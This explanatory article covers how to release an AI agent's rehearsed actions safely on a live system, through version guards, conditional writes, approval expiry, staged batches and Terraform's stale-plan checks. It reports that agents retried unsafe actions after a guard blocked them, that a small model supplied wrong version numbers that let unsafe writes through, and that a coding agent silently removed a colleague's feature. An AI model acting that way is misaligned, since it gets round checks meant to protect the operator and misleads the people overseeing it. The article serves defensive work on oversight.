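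The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone managing a real database. Anthropic was also arguing for making the automated check the default. But its figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97 percent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 percent of Claude's plans. The gap suggests that people consider a decision more carefully when it covers a whole piece of work, though the reason may be that plans contain more to object to.

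A rehearsal lets the operator ask a reviewer for one decision about release instead of thousands of small ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one.

A better display helps reviewers somewhat. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers who saw the combined consequence of an agent's steps decided faster than reviewers who saw a log with the same evidence. They also made fewer unsafe approvals, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully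 more accurate, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a display improves accuracy.

For the deletion, the manager could see how many rows each table lost, the accounts with the highest past spending, every account with a recent staff note, and a random sample of 100 others. The high-spending accounts and those with notes deserve most of the manager's time, since a random sample would probably miss a mistake that affects only a few customers.

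### The gap between check and use

Programmers call the interval between checking a condition and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined it in language-model agents, which may check something with one tool and act on it with another several steps later. One remedy it proposes is to merge the two calls into a single tool. A rehearsal makes the gap much longer, because the operator's information dates from when the replica was made, two days ago in this example.

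The company could close the gap by preventing all changes to the database until the deletion is finished, but then nobody could place an order for two days. It is less disruptive to allow changes and have a guard block the deletion if any of them are relevant.

One kind of guard gives each account a version number that goes up with every edit, and the deletion proceeds only if the number matches the one in the rehearsal. Another kind is a conditional write, which tests the facts that matter, such as "delete account 4,182 if its last login was before this date and it owes nothing". If a clerk corrects the spelling of the customer's street, the version guard blocks the deletion and the conditional write allows it.

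*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) compared such guards on sixteen operations in a PostgreSQL database, including deleting a file and granting someone access. In the main test, another program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Some of these changes made the planned action unsafe, and others were harmless.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts | Harmless changes that caused a block |
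|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the row's version has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Conditional write | 0% | 0% |

The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the percentages don't show how often each problem would occur in practice. When changes arrived at random times, a separate check let unsafe writes through in at most 0.2 percent of attempts. Checking just before the write therefore removes most of the risk, and the rest can be removed by making the check part of the write itself.

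A conditional write tests only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tried it on five dangers that their conditions left out, and it stopped none of them. The version guard stopped three. Both guards missed a case in which another program began using a file that the agent was about to delete, because that use was recorded in another table and the file's own row hadn't changed. Both could miss a new invoice in the same way when the company deletes a customer.

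Adding a condition that nobody was using the file worked only if the other program had finished recording its use before the deletion began. When the two overlapped, the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials. Requiring both programs to lock the file's row before doing anything else eliminated the error. For an irreversible deletion, it seems sensible to combine conditions, locks and version numbers, even though edits such as a corrected street name will postpone a few deletions.

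The software should record the version numbers and supply them itself. In 43.7 percent of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the row's new version, so the guard let an unsafe write through. Across three models, this happened in 4.9 percent of decisions, compared with none when the software supplied the recorded number.

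An agent may also retry an action after a guard has stopped it. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed, and gave them a possibly outdated view of the data, the agents repeated the unsafe action 48.2 percent of the time. The rate fell to 1.6 percent when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. The models were small, and stronger ones may respond better to a vague refusal, but a clear message takes almost no extra work to provide.

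### When an approval expires

Data checks can't detect every reason to reconsider. The manager may have approved the deletion before learning that a court had ordered the company to keep its customer records. An approval therefore needs an expiry time and a way to withdraw it.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to its source, the current state of the task, the plan version and an expiry time, and allows it to be used only once. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before execution starts, so if the system then crashes, nobody can reuse the approval to send a second payment.

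An action that is waiting for information needs a time limit too. For each such hold, Wang and colleagues require a record of what would end the wait, the deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes.

The rate of change can help the operator choose the limit. In the example, 830 accounts joined or left the matching set in 48 hours, or about 17 an hour. If that rate continues, about 70 will change during a four-hour approval. Even if the operator rehearses again, the new list won't exactly match a busy live database by the time it is approved, so the operator has to decide which differences are acceptable.

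### How Terraform treats a stale plan

Terraform, the server-management program mentioned earlier, includes much of this procedure in its normal workflow. *Running Terraform in automation*, a guide from its maker, HashiCorp, recommends that a person review the saved plan before anyone applies it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing it the saved plan file as approval, so it doesn't ask for further confirmation. Terraform also rejects new planning options at that stage, so nobody can change an approved plan while applying it.

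Terraform keeps a record of the servers it manages. A user on HashiCorp's forum explains in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* that each new version of this record has a higher serial number. A saved plan contains the serial number it was based on and an identifier for that series of records. Terraform applies the plan only if both match the latest record. Otherwise it stops, with the error "Saved plan is stale" if the serial number differs or another error if the identifier does.

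Suppose two operators each make a plan from record 57. Applying one plan creates record 58, so Terraform will reject the other, even if it concerns a different server. This is as strict as blocking the deletion whenever anything in the database has changed. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time.

The serial number tracks Terraform's record of the servers, so it stays the same if someone changes a server by hand. During execution, Terraform plans each change again and compares the result with the approved plan, according to HashiCorp's *Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*. It also raises an error if the final values differ from the planned ones.

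In HashiCorp's hosted service, users who run Terraform from the command line can preview a change, but they can't apply that preview as a saved plan. Applying the change starts a new run, which may include changes nobody has reviewed if the servers have changed since the preview. Similarly, if the deletion query for the 790 accounts is run again on Wednesday, it may select accounts nobody has reviewed.

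### Comparing the live result with the rehearsal

In some systems, an action's changes can be compared with the approved ones before they become final. EffectMatch runs a database command inside a transaction and keeps the transaction open while it collects every change, including those made by the database's own rules. It commits the changes if they match the approved ones and otherwise cancels the transaction. In the researchers' example, an agent marks an invoice as paid and a database rule creates a notification that nobody approved, so EffectMatch cancels both changes.

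Zhang and colleagues tested this on three database tasks by introducing hidden extra writes, missing rows and altered values. Ordinary execution and a rule that checked only the visible command both accepted all 27 faulty results. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and completed all nine fault-free runs. On a wider set of 206 business tasks, it completed all 618 fault-free runs, while a workflow that stopped after any tool error failed to complete 21 of them. The researchers planted the faults and supplied the correct results, so the tests don't show how often a real approval would describe the right result.

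Comparing the live result with the rehearsed one can reveal a fault in the replica. Suppose the replica lacks a rule that deletes a customer's old invoices along with the account. The rehearsal deletes 14,200 accounts and no invoices, and the manager approves that result. When the live transaction also deletes invoices, the comparison shows the mismatch while the database can still cancel the deletion.

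A bank or email service usually can't hold an action open like this, so EffectMatch checks the result afterwards and blocks any later steps that depend on it, but it can't reverse the action. If the service's reply gets lost, EffectMatch treats the outcome as unknown and doesn't resend the request.

Comparing final answers isn't enough, because two runs can reach the same answer in different ways. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two purchasing runs that both end in approval. In one, the budget check succeeded, while in the other it timed out and someone made an informal exception. In one of the paper's tests, a detector that saw only the recorded path classified all 40 hidden timeouts as harmless. A rehearsal record should therefore include timeouts, software versions and who authorised each step.

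If the live run differs from the rehearsal, the agent could make a new plan. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a web agent that compares each result with the expected one and, if they differ, abandons the rest of its plan and works out another way to reach its goal. Replanning is reasonable while filling in a form, but before an irreversible step it would replace the rehearsed plan with an untested one.

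### Coding agents in a changing workspace

How much freedom to give an agent depends partly on how well it copes with changes during a task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 coding agents. Each agent began a programming task normally. At a chosen point, the researchers saved its history and workspace and continued from there twice, once with no change and once with a change that mattered to the task. By comparing the two runs, they could tell whether the change had caused a failure or the agent would probably have failed anyway.

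The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 120 scenarios in 12 groups. The changes include a colleague's edits, a revised goal, an expired login session and test results that no longer apply to the current code. Every scenario can still be solved after the change. The researchers introduced each change at nine points, giving 1,080 planned comparisons per agent.

| Agent | Success without the change | Success with the change | Share of successes without the change that also succeeded with it |
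|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |

All 17 agents did worse with the change. None succeeded in both versions of a scenario when the change affected its tools or login session, or when its evidence had gone out of date. An agent meets similar conditions when it moves from a replica to the live system some time after a rehearsal.

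Ordinary tests didn't always reveal the failures. In one case, a colleague added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was working. The agent first used the feature, then removed it while fixing the original problem, and all 39 original tests still passed. In another case, the agent looked up the current evidence, edited the code again, and never checked whether the evidence still applied.

Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, which also required an agent to preserve other people's work and obtain fresh evidence after the change. The researchers also designed every change to matter, whereas many real changes don't. The scores therefore don't reliably estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use, but they are a strong reason not to assume that a capable agent will adapt safely.

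Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the agents by telling them that something had changed, giving them a fresh view of the workspace, and removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of success in both versions by 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, though it remained below 18 percent. Removing the old conversation usually helped most. An operator who wants an agent to act live after a rehearsal should probably start a new session with current data instead of continuing the old one.

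### A fixed plan or a free agent

On Wednesday morning, the company has several ways to carry out the deletion.

| Method | Accounts deleted | Deleted although they no longer qualify | Deleted without rehearsal or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the saved list | 14,200 | 40 | 0 |
| Run the saved list with conditions | 14,160 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the query again | 14,950 | 0 | 790 |
| Give the agent the task again | Unknown until it acts | Unknown | At least 790 if it matches the same accounts |

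Plan rehearsal leads to one of the first two methods, so the live system runs the same plan that ran in the replica. If the plan has conditions, it can skip the 40 accounts, but it can't add the 790, which have to wait for another rehearsal and approval. That took two days last time.

In the last method, which follows from rehearsing the agent, the agent can include the 790 accounts immediately and might notice that many of them came from the same promotion. But it chooses every account again, so the operator can infer little about the new result from the manager's approval of Monday's.

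The choice depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm from a wrong action. Suppose keeping an inactive account for another week costs one cent, wrongly deleting one costs $200, and 1 percent of the 790 deletions would be mistakes. Keeping all the accounts for another week would cost $7.90, while deleting them without review would cost $1,580 on average, so the fixed plan is better. When an agent is containing a cyberattack, an hour's delay could do more damage than a wrong command, and the network may have changed too much for a fixed plan to work.

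The operator can often combine the two. The agent works freely on the live system with read-only access, then produces a fixed list of actions for rehearsal and release. A useful rule is that the software may drop items from the list during release but never add any. Cordon, a system that holds an agent's changes until they pass its checks, instead avoids the choice by releasing the work the agent has already done.

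Dropping items isn't always safe. If a plan moves money out of one account and into another, skipping only the second step leaves the money missing. Steps that depend on each other need to succeed or fail together.

### Releasing in stages

An operator can also limit the damage from a bad release by restricting what the agent or the plan does at first. In shadow mode, the agent receives live data and proposes actions, but staff continue to do the work. Suppose the agent selects 14,950 accounts and staff independently select 14,900, with 14,870 on both lists. Someone can then examine the 110 accounts that appear on only one list.

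Shadow mode uses current data and real requests, so nobody has to keep a replica up to date. It can't show what would happen after the agent's actions, because they never take place. For example, if the agent would have asked a customer a question, there is no reply to test it with. Shadow mode therefore suits single decisions better than long tasks.

The company could next delete a small first batch of 142 accounts, chosen at random, and check the results before deleting more. If 142 accounts on the full list were listed by mistake, the batch would have about a 76 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only ten were, the chance would be about 10 percent. A small batch is good at exposing common errors and limits the harm from them, but it is likely to miss rare ones.

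Someone also has to notice the error, and customers who haven't logged in for three years may not complain for months. At each hold point (a pause for approval, like those used when starting a nuclear reactor), the operator should therefore check signs that appear quickly, such as the number of rows lost from each table, errors in other programs, and changes in the company's total unpaid invoices. The operator also has to recheck the live data before every batch.

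The company could also delay the permanent effect. It could hide the accounts for 30 days and let customers or staff restore them before the database erases them. Scheduling a payment for later gives the operator a similar chance to cancel it. The delay protects the company only if someone is likely to discover the mistake in time.

It also creates a new gap between check and use. If a customer restores an account on day 20, a program that erases everything on the original list on day 30 would still delete that account. The final deletion therefore needs its own conditional write.

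### An action that can't be divided or delayed

Some actions can't be tried in a small batch first or held for a waiting period. Suppose a company must pay $2 million by five o'clock to finish buying a warehouse. The seller won't accept partial payment, and the bank can't recall the money after sending it. A rehearsal with a test account can't confirm that the money will reach the seller.

The company can still narrow the agent's authority by allowing it to trigger only one payment, for that amount, to that account, before five o'clock. Where a service allows it, EffectMatch builds the request from the approved record, so the agent can't add or change fields. It also attaches a unique number to the request so the bank can recognise a duplicate if the reply gets lost.

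An independent limit protects against errors in that arrangement. For example, the bank could refuse any payment above $2 million or to an account that the company hasn't registered. This limit has to work before the action starts because nothing can take over once the money has gone, whereas runtime assurance on an aircraft can take over during flight.

Neither protection would catch a fraudster's account number that the company had registered by mistake. A person has to confirm the account, preferably by phoning the seller on a number from an earlier contract. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' results. Those results suggest giving the decision to someone who hasn't just answered 50 routine prompts, and asking that person to check a specific fact instead of simply pressing "approve".

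The reviewer also needs to know what refusing would cost. If missing the deadline costs $50,000 and paying the wrong account loses the full $2 million, the company should not pay when the chance of a wrong account is above 2.5 percent. That chance may be hard to estimate if nobody can reach the seller before five, but the reviewer still knows how much doubt justifies missing the deadline.
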